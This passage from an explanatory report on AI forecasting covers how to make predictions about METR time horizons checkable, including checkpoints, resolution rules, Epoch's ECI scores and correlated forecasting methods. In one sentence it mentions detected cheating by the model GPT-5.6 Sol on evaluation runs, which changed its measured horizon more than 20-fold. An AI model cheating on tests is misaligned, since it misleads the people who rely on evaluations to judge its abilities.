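| "AI progress is now twice as fast" | METR's estimate for one company, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible | "METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025" |

### Making the forecast checkable

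A forecast needs a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For the worked example, it could read: "There is a 70% probability that, by December 31, 2028, a publicly available model will have an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours on TH2 or the suite that replaces it, with detected cheating counted as failure." The rule about cheating is necessary because GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon changed more than 20-fold depending on how runs with detected cheating were treated.

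METR may not be able to measure a 167-hour horizon, because it would need many tasks that take a person a month or longer. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that METR could build enough similar tasks to measure the best models through the end of the year. If METR has only an even chance of publishing a usable figure, the chance that it reports 167 hours by the deadline is closer to 35% than 70%. The forecaster can give the two probabilities separately, or cancel the forecast if no figure appears.

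An earlier checkpoint, such as the end of 2027, can also help distinguish the two paces. By then, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 540 hours at the faster pace and 150 at the slower one. A mid-2027 checkpoint would be much less useful because the two projections would differ by less than one doubling. Comparisons on a single suite work best, because METR finds somewhat less error in comparing two models than in estimating either model's horizon.

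A forecast with percentiles, such as Cotra's January forecast, is easier to score than a single date. But one result is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated. If they are, about seven of every ten forecasts made at 70% should come true.

If the claim is about effects in the world, each step between the horizon and the effect needs its own test. Malo and colleagues split the idea that companies will build software instead of buying it into five steps, from more capable agents to fewer purchases, and list the evidence that would count against each. A longer doubling time would count against the first step, and unchanged software spending and installations would count against the last. So far, agents have improved quickly and people are publishing more software, as the early steps require, but purchased software has gained a larger share of US investment.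 In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents.

The ECI is one of several measures that can show whether a rising horizon reflects broader progress. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it in software, 164 to 167. A forecast about programming should therefore use the software score. The ECI is only partly independent of the horizon, since both rely on benchmarks with checkable answers.

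Human reviews of finished work, such as Hong's test and METR's study with maintainers, can reveal faults that automatic scoring misses. Completion rates inside AI companies cover messier tasks, and trials with developers measure time saved. If the horizon keeps doubling while these measures barely change, the forecaster should lower the probability of a practical effect, even if the horizon forecast was right.

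Several methods can also agree because they share evidence. Lifland and colleagues used six methods to predict when AI companies would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Most of the predictions fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's report on Anthropic was the largest influence on the group's forecasts. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, several of the six dates are too early for the same reason.
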